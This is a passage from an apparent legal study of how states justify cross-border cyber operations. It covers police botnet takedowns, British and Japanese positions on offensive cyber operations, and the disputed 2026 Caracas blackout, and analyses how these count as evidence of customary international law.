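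The FBI relied on a rule of criminal procedure that lets one judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more US judicial districts. It used the same rule in April 2021 to remove back doors from hacked Microsoft Exchange email servers, and the application by the US Department of Justice (2021) covered servers "located in the United States". The US Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China* describes an operation that may have reached computers abroad. The botnet consisted of more than 200,000 devices in the United States and elsewhere, but this does not show where the FBI sent its commands.

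These limits could mean that American officials think they need another state's consent to delete malware on computers in its territory. They could equally mean that the rule was written for American districts and prosecutors stayed within it. The warrants do not show which explanation is right. Either way, an American judge could not have given the FBI any rights in Nigeria.

In the Emotet operation, the United States was, unusually, a host state. A foreign police force was changing software on American computers, about 2,000 of them by 19 February 2021, and the United States did not protest. Newman asked for a warrant "out of an abundance of caution", in case a court decided that the FBI and the foreign police were running a joint venture. The FBI was worried that American officers might be taking part in a search without a warrant. Newman did not discuss whether the foreign police were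 infringing American sovereignty. The FBI was cooperating with that force and approved of the operation, so the lack of a protest is a sign of consent to this one operation, but it is weak evidence of what the United States would accept from a force it did not trust.

The consent may not have covered everything. WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021), an alert for water companies, relayed doubts about whether the April uninstall also applied to American machines.

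### TrickBot: two attacks on one network

Military forces have used the same technique as police. TrickBot was a botnet that often reached its victims through Emotet. In the autumn of 2020, American officials feared that criminals would use TrickBot to hit election systems with ransomware. On 22 September, somebody sent infected machines a new settings file that gave the control server's address as 127.0.0.1. Every computer uses that address to refer to itself, so the infected machines tried to contact themselves instead of the control server. The same thing happened on 1 October. About a week later, the Washington Post, citing four unnamed officials, reported that US Cyber Command was responsible. The command did not acknowledge the operation.

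On 12 October, Microsoft announced its own attack on TrickBot and published the legal basis for it. A federal court in Virginia had allowed the company to have TrickBot's servers disabled, partly on the ground that the malware copied Microsoft's code in breach of copyright. Microsoft reported that by 18 October it and its partners had taken down 120 of the 128 servers they had identified around the world. The court's order could compel hosting companies in the United States, but elsewhere Microsoft had to rely on local companies to cooperate. TrickBot's operators recovered from both attacks and kept the botnet going for more than a year.

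Cyber Command's reported operation was very similar to the one police carried out against Emotet four months later. In both cases, infected computers in many countries received a file that cut them off from the criminals. The police published what they had done, while the command said nothing. Since the acts were so similar, the command's secrecy probably has to do with how it gained access. The police had seized servers on their own territory through a legal process they could describe in court, whereas Cyber Command presumably had to break into somebody's system and would not want to reveal how.

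Microsoft's public takedown is weaker evidence of customary international law than it looks, because it was a company's act. The court's order was an act of the United States, but it applied American law to a dispute between Microsoft and unnamed criminals. The military operation would be state practice if the government admitted it. Because it has not, a host country that wanted to complain about the false settings file could cite only a newspaper report.

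### What police seized in 2026

Takedown announcements have become routine, but they do not always mean that anyone touched a foreign server. On 26 August 2026 the FBI and the Justice Department acted against QTFY, a Chinese state-sponsored group that had broken into American federal agencies and worked through a front company in Nanjing. They seized three domain names under court orders, which cut off access to the group's two main platforms, QScan and QTRouter (Kapko, 2026, *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*). The American telecoms company Lumen helped. Kapko mentions no foreign government partner and no seized servers.

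A domain name works like a directory entry that leads users to a server. Police can redirect it through the company that keeps the directory, and if that company is American, an American court order is enough. The server itself stays where it was. *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the research firm TRM Labs made the same point when the FBI seized the domain of Virtualine, a hosting company popular with criminals, in October. A domain seizure does not by itself show that customers have lost the machines behind it. The QTFY case therefore shows that a Chinese operation can be disrupted from outside China, but it is not evidence of a right to disable servers there.

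Gootloader infected the computers of people who clicked on fake legal documents on hacked websites, and its operators sold access to those computers to ransomware gangs. The action against it, announced on 12 November 2026, took down 14 servers in the Netherlands, according to the Dutch police announcement, *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (Politie, 2026). Otto (2026) gives the same total for Gootloader worldwide in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, so all of the counted servers were apparently on Dutch soil, where Dutch police needed no other country's permission. The Netherlands and its partners also seized 218 domain names and cleaned 681 infected websites. Germany, Denmark, Britain, the United States and Canada cooperated, with support from Europol and its judicial counterpart, Eurojust.

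Cleaning the infected websites is the part of the operation that may have crossed borders without consent. The US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) says that the department and its partners removed the malware from more than 100 servers "with court authorization" and seized American domain names. It does not say how many of the servers were outside the cooperating countries. Some of the work went through internet providers and national response teams, which would normally involve the host country.

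### Permission or indifference?

Police cite law far more readily than soldiers do, but they nearly always cite their own country's law, which does not determine what their government owes another state, such as Peru. These operations therefore sit at step five of the six-step scale, acknowledgement without a legal claim.

They would probably benefit from a legal claim, because international law strictly limits police work abroad. The *Lotus* judgment, which Corn and Taylor read as permissive, also held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule allows it. A French officer who wants to search a flat in Lima needs Peru's agreement. The Budapest Convention of 2001, the best-known treaty on cybercrime, lets police access stored data in another member state without that state's permission only if the data are public or someone entitled to disclose them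 consents. The convention does not provide for deleting data.

Police might reply that they never entered Peru, since the infected computer contacted a server in France and collected the command itself. This is a good answer if they only recorded the contact, but a weaker one if they sent a deletion command, because that command ran on the computer in Peru and changed it.

The argument for tacit permission is that police have publicly announced such clean-ups since at least 2019, and no state is publicly known to have protested. Governments have had a chance to react, and many of them belong to the group that carries out the clean-ups. If states regarded a removal command from abroad as a violation of their sovereignty, at least one would probably have said so by now, particularly those, such as China and Iran, that usually guard their control over domestic networks.

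But a state's silence counts as agreement only where the circumstances called for a reaction, and here they mostly did not. The police removed a few files that the computers' owners never wanted and that were helping criminals to rob people. A foreign ministry that protested would have been defending malware. It might also not have known that there was anything to protest, because a press release that mentions a million computers "worldwide" does not give the number in each country. A state may welcome or ignore one helpful operation without agreeing that foreign police may enter computers on its territory in general.

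The PlugX campaign is the best evidence against reading silence as permission. The countries with the most infected computers did not take up the offer to clean them, and the French left those machines infected rather than treat silence as consent. A government that believed it had a general right to clean foreign computers would not have needed to leave them, but one campaign, designed by a company, cannot show that other governments are as cautious. China's and Iran's silence about PlugX is also not evidence of acceptance, because the police are not known to have cleaned anything there without being asked.

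Seizures of the servers at the centre of these networks are even weaker evidence of a right to act without consent, because police generally made them at home or with the host's help. The remaining evidence comes from infected computers in countries that took no part, above all in the Retadup and Emotet cases. Those countries' silence might support a narrow permission to remove malware from a victim's machine when the removal does no other harm, but even that is doubtful while no acting state has claimed such a right. Governments' reactions would be a better test if a removal command crashed a hospital's computers, or if police sent one to a country that had turned the offer down, but neither is known to have happened.

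## Britain and Japan: announced powers, undisclosed operations

Britain and Japan have publicly discussed the law on breaking into foreign computer systems but said little about particular operations, unlike police forces, which describe their operations but rarely mention international law. Britain has said for years that it attacks computer systems abroad and has set out which international rules it thinks apply, but it hardly ever identifies a target. Japan passed legislation in 2025 that lets its police and armed forces break into servers in other countries, after a public debate about whether this would be lawful. Other governments therefore have more legal argument to respond to than they had after Stuxnet or Glowing Symphony, but very few publicly known operations to apply it to.

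### What Britain has admitted

In April 2018 Jeremy Fleming, then director of GCHQ, said in a speech in Manchester that the agency and the Ministry of Defence had run a major cyber campaign against Islamic State. He said it had helped to suppress the group's propaganda, made its attacks harder to coordinate and protected coalition troops. He named no server or host country. He said GCHQ used such capabilities only in line with domestic and international law but identified no rule, so the campaign stays on step five of the six-step scale.

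Britain set up the National Cyber Force in 2020. It combines military personnel with intelligence officers from agencies including GCHQ and MI6, according to Newsweek's *The secret cyber attack war is coming into the open*. In April 2023 the force published its principles in *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice*, promising operations that were accountable, precise and calibrated. It said it often targets opponents' thinking more than their machines, for example by making them distrust their equipment or the information they receive. The force wrote that it carried out operations every day but gave no details of them.

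It also wrote that it sometimes wants opponents not to realise that a cyber operation caused their problems. By its own account, then, some of its operations are too well hidden to count as state practice.

General Sir Rob Magowan, who heads Britain's Cyber and Specialist Operations Command, went a little further in November 2026. Sky News asked him whether the National Cyber Force was conducting offensive operations, and he replied, "Absolutely—and we've been clear about that." Newsweek presented his interview as confirmation that Britain was carrying out offensive operations against Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. A Russian state broadcaster's website reported it under the headline *В Великобритании признали проведение киберопераций против России и Китая* ("Britain has admitted conducting cyber operations against Russia and China") (Kazakov, 2026).

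The quotations are narrower than that. In Newsweek's account, Magowan said that the four countries posed threats to Britain and were carrying out cyber operations of their own. Kazakov quotes the same reply in Russian translation and, after an ellipsis, also quotes him as saying that Britain had been very clear that the four threatened its way of life. Magowan also said they needed to understand that "there's going to be a cost to them" for operating in cyberspace. He does not say in any of the quoted sentences that Britain attacks systems in those countries, and he declined to identify specific operations. But that is the natural conclusion, and he presumably wanted their governments to draw it. His remarks about the four countries are therefore an official hint, step four on the scale.

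He gave no legal reason either. He said "I wouldn't say we're at war, but we're not at peace either", and placed Britain in a "grey zone" below open conflict. International law has no such zone, and peacetime rules, including those on force and intervention, apply below the threshold of armed conflict. Talk of imposing a cost is also hard to reconcile with the rule that countermeasures may not be used as punishment.

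Jason Healey, a former White House director of cyber policy, doubted that such openness intimidates anyone. He told Newsweek that governments talk about their operations because such operations are now a normal part of military work, and because publicity helps commands win budgets and officers win promotion. If he is right, other states can learn little from the new openness about Britain's view of the law.

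No formal protest seems to have followed the interview, and it is hard to see what Moscow or Beijing could have protested about, since Magowan gave them no date, damage or culprit. France had all three in a case a few weeks earlier. On the night of 11 October, hackers altered the defrosting controls of refrigerators at more than 700 French shops, ruining food and starting fires at at least 15 of them. On 9 November the French authorities blamed a unit linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the foreign ministry condemned the attack the next day. Iran denied the accusation.

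### Britain's legal position

About six weeks after Fleming's speech, Jeremy Wright, then attorney general, set out the British view of the law at the London think tank Chatham House. He accepted that sovereignty is a fundamental principle but was not persuaded that it produces a specific rule for cyber operations beyond the ban on intervention. He said the government's position was that no such rule existed. Corn and Taylor had argued much the same the year before, but in a personal capacity. Wright was speaking for a state, so his speech is direct evidence of *opinio juris*.

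On this view, non-intervention is the main limit on operations short of force. Wright's examples of unlawful intervention included altering the result of an election and attacking the stability of a country's financial system. Suella Braverman, a later attorney general, expanded on the rule at Chatham House in May 2022. She said an operation can be coercive if it deprives a state of control over matters it may decide freely, and gave examples from energy, medical care, the economy and democratic processes.

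Braverman's reading restores some of the protection that Wright's denial of a sovereignty rule removes. A hostile state that shut down British hospitals would be breaking the law even if it made no demands. But the same reading restricts the National Cyber Force, which would need a legal excuse to do the same abroad. Deleting a criminal's files from a rented server would still be outside the prohibition, as long as the host country kept full control of its own affairs. The British position is therefore most permissive about the small, precise operations that the force says it prefers.

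Wright also denied that a state must always warn its opponent before taking a countermeasure, because a warning could expose highly sensitive capabilities. The concern is reasonable, but acting without warning makes countermeasures harder to check. A state that receives no warning, and may mistake the attack for a fault, cannot know that it is being asked to stop anything. The operation might still end the breach by disabling the tools used for it, but other governments would not know that Britain had claimed an excuse and so could not judge whether it was a good one.

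Britain's speeches are good evidence of its general view of the law, but they do not establish what legal basis it claims for any particular operation. Britain says that no rule forbids minor intrusions and that it carries out offensive operations, but it has not said why it considers those operations lawful. Some may have rested on the host's consent, on self-defence or on a countermeasure. Under *Nicaragua*, nobody else may choose a justification on Britain's behalf.

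### Who may enter a server under Japanese law

Japan's policy of "active cyber defence" comes from the National Security Strategy of December 2022, which aimed to make the country's cyber defences at least as good as those of the leading Western countries. On 16 May 2025, parliament passed two laws to carry out the policy. *「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価* (Yamaguchi 2025), a study for the Defence Ministry's research institute, explains the part called "access and neutralisation". Officials trace an attack to a server or an infected device, enter it, inspect the malicious program and then delete or stop it.

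The police have the main role. They may act when they find or suspect a cyber attack and there is an urgent need, because leaving it alone could cause serious harm to life, health or property. For a server in another country, the procedure is as follows:

1. The police consult the foreign minister, who considers whether the action would be compatible with international law.
2. An independent commission takes the result into account and decides whether to approve.
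3. The police order the machine's administrator to remove the malicious code, or remove it themselves.
4. They notify the administrator of what they have done.

If there is no time to get the commission's approval, the police may act first, but they must report to the commission, which then reviews the action.

The Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, may protect their own computers in this way, and those of American forces in Japan if the Americans ask and the defence minister agrees. The Self-Defense Forces need an order from the prime minister to defend critical infrastructure or other important civilian systems. For such an order, the attack must come from abroad and be especially organised and planned, which Yamaguchi takes to mean that a foreign state or a state-supported group is behind it. It must also threaten serious damage to national or public security, and the military's special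 skills or information must be indispensable. The commission that oversees the police must request or agree to the order, and the military always acts jointly with the police. The Cabinet Secretariat coordinates the two, according to the Defence Ministry's *アクセス・無害化措置で自衛隊はなにをするの？* (2025).

These powers took effect on 1 October 2026. The government's powers to collect and act on communications data do not start until 23 November 2027, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). The expert panel that advised the government on the legislation had called the analysis of such data essential for mapping an attacker's network. Until November 2027, Japanese officials may have to identify foreign servers with less evidence than the panel thought they needed, and a mistake could affect an innocent company in another country.

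### What the government told parliament

Japan could not avoid the question of foreign servers. The expert panel observed in *サイバー安全保障分野での対応能力の向上に向けた提言* (2024) that many of the hijacked devices and control servers used in attacks are thought to be outside Japan's jurisdiction. Opponents raised the issue after the laws had passed. Japan Press Weekly, which is close to the Japanese Communist Party, warned in *Gov't strategy will allow for constant surveillance of general public* (2025) that action against a foreign server could count as a pre-emptive act of war.

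Masaaki Taira, the minister for cyber security, told a parliamentary committee in March 2025 that international law permits such action in certain circumstances. In another answer that Yamaguchi quotes, the government described it as an exercise of police power, limited to the minimum necessary to prevent serious harm. The government did not expect the targeted servers to suffer physical damage or lose their normal functions, or the situation to escalate. If officials keep to that description, the action will fall well short of a use of force, and the warning about an act of war is exaggerated.

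A senior figure in the administration described the powers less carefully when they came into force, telling TV Asahi News that Japan could now move first and go on the offensive, and comparing this to the ability to strike enemy bases (*「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置*, 2026). An anonymous remark carries much less authority than an answer to parliament, but foreign governments will have read both.

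The parliamentary answers that Yamaguchi quotes do not name the legal rule Japan would rely on. The panel was more specific, though its members were advisers and could not commit the government. They thought it difficult to decide in advance which operations would infringe another state's sovereignty, because that depends on each operation's effects and purpose and on the nature of its target. Some operations would break no rule. For the rest, the panel identified two excuses, countermeasures and necessity, and judged necessity easier to use in practice.

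The panel's main objection to countermeasures was that Japan would have to prove an earlier breach by the other state and show that its response was proportionate to the harm. Yamaguchi adds two difficulties. First, many attackers are criminals with no link to a government, so the host state may have committed no breach unless it knew of the attack and failed in a duty to stop it. States disagree about how far that duty applies in cyberspace. Second, the Japanese scheme is meant to act before the damage occurs, which raises the same timing problem as the 2018 outage in St Petersburg. He suggests that Japan could in some cases rely on an earlier breach for which the other state had not yet made amends.

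### How far necessity would stretch

A state that pleads necessity does not have to accuse anybody. But the plea requires a grave and imminent danger that the state cannot avert in any other way. The state must also not have contributed substantially to the danger, and the panel noted that its action must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state.

The government gave parliament an example of an urgent case in which officials find a household or office device infected with malware. The malware has not yet done anything, but it regularly contacts a control server, so the attacker could use the device at any moment. Yamaguchi thinks this could satisfy the imminence requirement. He contrasts it with finding malware in critical infrastructure when nobody knows what would trigger it or what damage it could do, which earlier scholars considered too uncertain to qualify.

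That distinction is weaker than it looks, because ordinary botnets also contact their control servers regularly, as the Emotet case showed, and a criminal could give the order at any time. If that were enough, a state could invoke necessity against almost any botnet at almost any time. The example becomes more convincing if officials also know that the malware could, say, cut off a city's electricity. The Dutch government, which Yamaguchi cites, gives the loss of all internet access and severe harm to financial markets as examples of sufficiently grave danger, and says that inconvenience is not enough.

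An operation could also satisfy the Japanese statute and still fail the international test of necessity. The police may act to prevent serious harm to property, but not every serious loss of property threatens an essential interest of the state. The consultation with the foreign minister has to catch such cases.

The requirement that there be no other way is probably the hardest to meet. Japan could instead block the malicious traffic, install a software update or go through the courts. Yamaguchi argues that such alternatives rule out the plea only if they would have worked, and that critics should judge the decision by what officials knew at the time. He recommends that officials prepare graduated plans and try milder measures first. Japan could also ask the host government for help. If the server were in a friendly country with a capable police force, Japan would need to explain why a request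 would have failed or taken too long. Its case would be weak if the attackers had used a well-known flaw that Japanese companies had neglected to fix.

An American operation that the panel's secretariat cited as a foreign example does not resolve these problems. It targeted a botnet of old office and home routers that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, used to disguise its attacks. The FBI had the infected routers send identifying information, selected those in the United States and deleted the malware from them. It also changed their settings to block reinfection, which restarting a router would undo. It had tested its commands on the relevant Cisco and Netgear models. Japan could usefully copy the testing, but the FBI left the infected routers in other countries alone, so the case is not a precedent for acting on devices abroad.

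### Two different kinds of evidence

Suppose that Britain and Japan each deleted the same malware from the same server in Brazil, without Brazil's permission. On Wright's view, Britain would have broken no rule as long as it had not coerced Brazil. That argument would weaken the case for a rule protecting Brazil's computers. If Japan pleaded necessity, it would strengthen that case, because it would be accepting that its action was otherwise unlawful and claiming that an emergency excused it.

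Russia or China could also adopt the British position to defend minor intrusions into British servers, without having to show any danger or earlier wrong. A state that copied the Japanese plea would have to describe its emergency and explain why nothing else would work, and other governments could test that explanation. Japan could still make the British type of argument, since the panel expected some operations to be lawful without any excuse, and Japan's published position on sovereignty focuses on operations that cause physical damage or loss of function. Some states, including China, take a stricter view of unauthorised entry.

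Japan's lawyers knew that they were helping to make international law. In *アクセス・無害化措置と国際法の関係*, a presentation to the panel, Sakai (2024) described active cyber defence as state practice through which new rules may develop. The panel agreed and urged caution for that reason. In *越境サイバー侵害行動に対する国際法の適用をめぐる国家実行の評価*, a study of how governments apply the law to cross-border cyber attacks, Nakamura connects their published positions with *opinio juris*. On that approach, the speeches at Chatham House and the answers in Tokyo both have some legal weight, even though they concern no particular server.

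Sceptics can reply that these are only promises, and that a government can easily promise harmless and lawful operations. Japan's description of minimal effects does not show what its officials will do when a power company is under attack. By early December 2026 the powers had been in force for only two months, and the announcements of their launch describe no operation. Other governments have had little reason to object to a power that has not affected them, so their silence about the Japanese statute does not mean that they accept it.

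The objection is right about operations, but it does not make the statute worthless. The International Law Commission treats legislation and official statements as forms of practice, not merely as predictions of it. A government's legal view can also be more credible when stated before an operation than after it, because the government does not yet know whether it will be the acting state or the victim. Japan's public debate is better evidence of legal views than years of unexplained operations.

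But customary law still requires a general practice, and the opinions of two countries do not amount to one. Japan could add much more by explaining its first operations. Its procedure should produce a legal assessment for every foreign server, because the police must consult the foreign minister. Yamaguchi recommends that when Japan acts against a foreign state's organs, it publish its reasons, aims and legal assessment, even if it keeps the technical methods secret. Publishing these would place an operation on step six of the scale. The law already requires Japan to notify the administrator of a rented server, but that would not place the operation on step six, because a hosting company cannot answer on behalf of its government.

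## The January 2026 blackout in Caracas

Early on 3 January 2026, parts of Caracas lost electricity while American helicopters flew in to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump suggested later that day that the United States had caused the blackout. He was referring to a specific incident, which General Magowan had not done when he talked about British cyber operations. The public evidence doesn't establish whether hackers, gunfire or both cut the power.

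The raid, called Operation Absolute Resolve, was plainly a use of force. More than 150 aircraft took part, and some attacked air defences to protect the helicopters. The helicopters reached Maduro's compound at 2:01 a.m. local time, and the raiding force captured him and his wife, Cilia Flores, to stand trial in the United States. Venezuela's interior minister said at least 100 people were killed, according to Just Security's *U.S. Allies and Adversaries' Reactions to Operation Absolute Resolve to Capture Maduro*.

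### How much of the city went dark

The state power company, Corpoelec, gave the most detailed account of the outage in a statement on 4 January, reproduced by Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm in conflicts. Corpoelec said the attack had severely damaged two substations, Panamericana and Escuela Militar, and put several transmission lines out of service. Its workers had restored power to some areas, but more than 40 named districts and housing estates were still without it a day after the raid.

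Other accounts describe a smaller outage. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* quotes Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan digital rights advocate, as saying that a widespread blackout "was never a thing" for her team in the country. She said the affected areas lost power for a couple of hours. The article also reports little sign on social media that most of the city had gone dark. Corpoelec's list is hard to reconcile with such a short outage, though the company had an interest in stressing the harm.

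The internet mostly kept working across Venezuela. The monitoring group NetBlocks, quoted in Security Affairs' *What is happening to the Internet in Venezuela?*, recorded a loss of connections in parts of Caracas that matched the power cuts. *How Did the Internet Respond in Venezuela on 3 January?* (Peirano, Faria and Acosta, 2026) reports that only one of the 42 Venezuelan measuring devices connected to RIPE Atlas, a global monitoring network, dropped out, and only briefly. The number of Venezuelan networks and address blocks visible to the rest of the internet fell by 1 to 4 per cent, reaching its lowest point hours after the raid.

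The simplest explanation is that local connections failed because the power went out. The attack also hit Cerro El Volcán, a site that dozens of telecommunications companies use, so physical damage may explain some of the lost connections. The measurements don't suggest that anyone attacked the internet itself, and they can't show what caused the power cuts.

### Code, bullets or both

The direct evidence for a cyber operation comes from unnamed American officials briefed on the raid, who told the New York Times that a cyberattack had cut power to Caracas and that the Pentagon had also been able to restore it. Barnes and Kurmanaev (2026), in *Cyberattack in Venezuela demonstrated precision of U.S. capabilities*, added that the military had used cyberweapons against air defence radar, although Venezuela's most powerful radar was not working anyway. According to SC Media's *Cyber strikes during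 Maduro's capture substantiated*, a summary of the Times story, the hackers restored most of the power within minutes, but some neighbourhoods near the base where Maduro was staying had none for up to three days.

Some circumstantial evidence supports the claims that a cyberattack cut the power. In Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout*, former US Air Force cyber officer Gary Barlet said that videos showed the lights going off at once, without the flicker of an ordinary rolling blackout. Several substations had power again within two hours, and Barlet thought that bombed substations would have taken longer to restore.

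The evidence of physical damage is much easier to check. Videos from two of the substations show bullet holes, wrecked equipment, blown doors and leaking oil. Others show fires at a third, inside the Fuerte Tiuna military complex. Airwars confirmed the locations of the damaged sites. The Venezuelan government blamed missiles. The grid operators and military specialists whom CyberScoop consulted agreed that the visible damage could have caused the outages without a cyberattack. One of them, Patrick Miller, asked why anyone planning to shoot up the substations would also need a cyberattack.

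Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, suggested that hackers might have cut the power first, so that more missiles got through, and that the missiles then kept it off. This would fit the different outage lengths in the Times story, since operators can close a switch in minutes but need much longer to replace a burnt transformer. In *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel adds graphite bombs, which disable electrical grids, to the likely causes. J. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that spies or Venezuelan accomplices could have flipped the switches by hand.

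The outage's duration alone doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Barlet took a recovery within two hours as a sign of hacking, while CyberScoop's experts took an outage of a couple of hours as a sign of physical attack. The grid was also old and badly maintained, so a small disturbance could have spread in ways nobody planned.

A combination of hacking and physical damage to substations seems the most likely explanation, but the evidence for hacking is weaker. Anyone can see the wrecked substations, whereas the claim of hacking relies on officials who released no technical evidence. Those officials also described their own side's work in the most flattering way, as a precise and reversible outage. Corpoelec's records might settle the matter, but Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos doubted that the utility had collected enough data.

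### The official words

Trump's first remark came in a telephone interview on the morning of the raid, when he said it had been "very dark all over, especially in Venezuela", according to Senate Democrats' *President Trump Calls in for a Live Interview* (2026). He may only have been describing the night.

He went further at a press conference later that day. According to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Discusses the Capture of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela* (2026), he said that most of the city's lights had been switched off thanks to "a certain expertise that we have". This comes close to admitting that the United States caused the blackout. But he didn't say who turned off the lights or how, and "expertise" could refer to graphite bombs or help from an insider at the power company as easily as to hacking. Trump added to the uncertainty three weeks later, when he told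 the New York Post about a secret weapon called the "Discombobulator". He said it had disrupted Venezuela's defences, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Wake of Venezuela, Nonkinetic Effects 'at the Forefront'*. CyberScoop understood him to mean that it had caused the blackout too.

At the same press conference, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that as the helicopters neared the coast, the United States began "layering different effects" from Space Command, Cyber Command and other agencies "to create a pathway". In military usage, an effect can be almost anything an action causes, including a jammed radio or a blinded radar. Caine didn't mention electricity and went straight on to aircraft and air defences. Gaudette pointed out that Cyber Command could have had many tasks that night other than cutting the power.

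Reporters combined Trump's remark about the lights with Caine's remark about Cyber Command and reasonably inferred that Cyber Command had a role in the blackout. Neither man mentioned the other's subject or drew that inference in public.

Cyber Command told Axios that it was "proud to support" the operation and was equipped to carry out orders "at any time and in any place". The first phrase confirms that it took part but not how, since months spent mapping the grid's weak points for the bombers would also count as support. The second describes only its general readiness. When CyberScoop asked about the outage, the command referred the question to the Pentagon, which did not answer. At a Senate hearing on 29 January, a general on the Joint Staff described a new "nonkinetic effects cell" that plans cyber and similar operations together with the rest of a mission, but he and a senior Pentagon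 official declined to discuss specific capabilities in public.

Together these remarks amount to an official hint, step four on the scale. In 2020, by contrast, Trump's one-word confirmation of the troll farm attack tied the United States to a known act. Custom grows from comparable instances, and a government reading his sentence about Caracas cannot tell whether a remote intrusion into the grid or gunfire at a substation cut the power. The sentence could belong on step five if the act in question were merely blacking out a city, because it credits the blackout to an American ability.

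Hints of this kind let a government take credit for a success and worry its opponents without exposing its methods. Hurel saw a tension between Cyber Command's habit of secrecy and a president's wish to show off American power, and a hint partly satisfies both. In Business Insider's *Trump says the US shut off the lights in Venezuela's capital* (2026), she said that a confirmation would have been the most public US communication yet about such effects. A confirmation would also have invited a question about the legal basis, which is easy to avoid with a hint.

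### Legal reasons for the raid

American officials did give reasons for the operation as a whole. When a reporter at the press conference asked whether the administration had notified any members of Congress in advance, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the operation "largely a law enforcement function". Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council on 5 January that the United States was not at war with Venezuela, that it had arrested an indicted drug trafficker, and that Maduro had not been a legitimate head of state.

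An arrest warrant gave the United States a reason to act under American law, but the *Lotus* rule that limits police work abroad applies equally to arrests. South Africa told the Council that arresting someone in another state's territory without its consent violates that state's sovereignty. Even if Maduro was illegitimate, the United States would still have needed permission from whoever could speak for Venezuela.

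Waltz had offered a better-known justification on television the day before. In *UN Ambassador Waltz defends US capture of Maduro*, Penley (2026) quotes him answering complaints about Article 2 of the Charter by invoking Article 51 and the "inherent right to self-defense". This is a legal claim of sorts because it cites a rule, but it is a thin one. It does not appear in the extracts from his Council speech that Just Security published.

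The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, had examined the plan in advance. Its 22-page opinion is dated 23 December 2025, and the government released a heavily redacted version on 13 January. On the main question, whether Trump needed approval from Congress, the lawyers concluded that he did not, because the raid would "not rise to the level of war in the constitutional sense", as Associated Press' *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026) reported.

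The opinion hurts the American case under international law more than it helps. Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers* found that the lawyers treated the UN Charter as not binding on the president in this context, yet accepted that the raid would be a use of force. The lawyers also wrote that military commanders had not described Maduro's actions as a direct or imminent threat to American forces, which leaves Waltz's self-defence claim with little support. *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela* (Pompilio, 2026) summarised the opinion as finding the raid consistent with international law, but the passage it quotes concerns the president's constitutional power to order arrests abroad, not the United States' obligations to other states.

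Bloomberg Government's *Trump OLC's Punt on the Global Legal Case for Venezuela Matters* criticised the omission. It argued that the lawyers could have based a self-defence case on the precedent of drone strikes against terrorists, and that making such arguments helps win allies' support. That case would have been hard to make, because few states would regard drug smuggling as an armed attack and, according to the opinion itself, intelligence agencies had trouble corroborating reports that Maduro directed the smuggling.

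None of these reasons deals with electricity. Just Security's reading mentions a "preparatory bombardment" and as many as 75 anti-aircraft sites along the route, but not the power grid, though the redactions could include a passage about it. The law-enforcement argument fits the blackout especially poorly. Police may cut the power to a house before they storm it, but that hardly justifies blacking out the surrounding districts in another country. If self-defence justified the raid, it might also justify an outage that protected the helicopters, provided the outage was necessary and proportionate, but the United States has not publicly made that argument.

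### Who protested, and about what

Venezuela singled out the attack on its grid in a statement by the power company Corpoelec, issued in the name of the republic and published by the energy ministry. The statement called the attack "a direct aggression against national sovereignty", cited the UN Charter, the Geneva Conventions and their first Additional Protocol, and accused the attackers of intentionally depriving people of essential services. It came sooner and was legally more specific than anything Iran said after Stuxnet. A power company has less authority than a foreign minister, but Corpoelec was speaking for the state.

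But the statement doesn't mention hacking. This is striking because Maduro had blamed an American cyber attack for a national blackout in 2019, though most experts attributed that blackout to a fire that destroyed transmission lines. In 2026 Trump had all but invited the same accusation, yet the government talked about missiles, perhaps because it could show the wrecked equipment on television. Corpoelec's protest is evidence that Venezuela thinks it unlawful to attack substations physically, but not of its view on switching them off remotely.

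At the Security Council, Venezuela's ambassador, Samuel Moncada, spoke mainly about the use of force, the kidnapping of a president and that president's immunity from arrest. He also alleged indiscriminate attacks on civilians and civilian property, which could include the substations, but none of his four requests to the Council concerned infrastructure.

Most other governments commented on the raid as a whole. Russia called it armed aggression, and Brazil and Mexico said it violated the Charter. France said it contravened the principle of the non-use of force. Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) described France as perhaps the most critical of Washington's traditional allies on the Council. Britain reaffirmed its commitment to international law without saying whether anyone had broken it, and Argentina praised the operation. Colombia came closest to mentioning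 the blackout when it condemned the bombing of "civilian and military infrastructure". In the extracts that Just Security published, no government mentions the power supply or a cyber operation.

The lack of a separate reaction to the outage does not show that other governments accepted it. They did not know that there had been a cyber operation, and those that had condemned the whole raid as unlawful had no need to address each part of it.

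The same caution applies to the protests and the praise. Brazil condemned an armed intervention with troops and bombs, so its statement isn't evidence that it would regard a blackout caused by code alone as a use of force. Argentina praised the capture of a man it called a dictator, but that doesn't commit it to the view that states may turn off each other's electricity.

A cyber operation is a better test of what governments accept when no military raid draws attention away from it. Venezuela may have suffered such an operation in December 2025, a week after American forces seized one of its tankers. A cyber attack took down the website of the state oil company, PDVSA, and reportedly halted cargo deliveries. PDVSA blamed the United States, but Hurel noted that independent researchers had not confirmed who was responsible, so other governments had only an accusation to go on.

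## Strikes on data centres in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine

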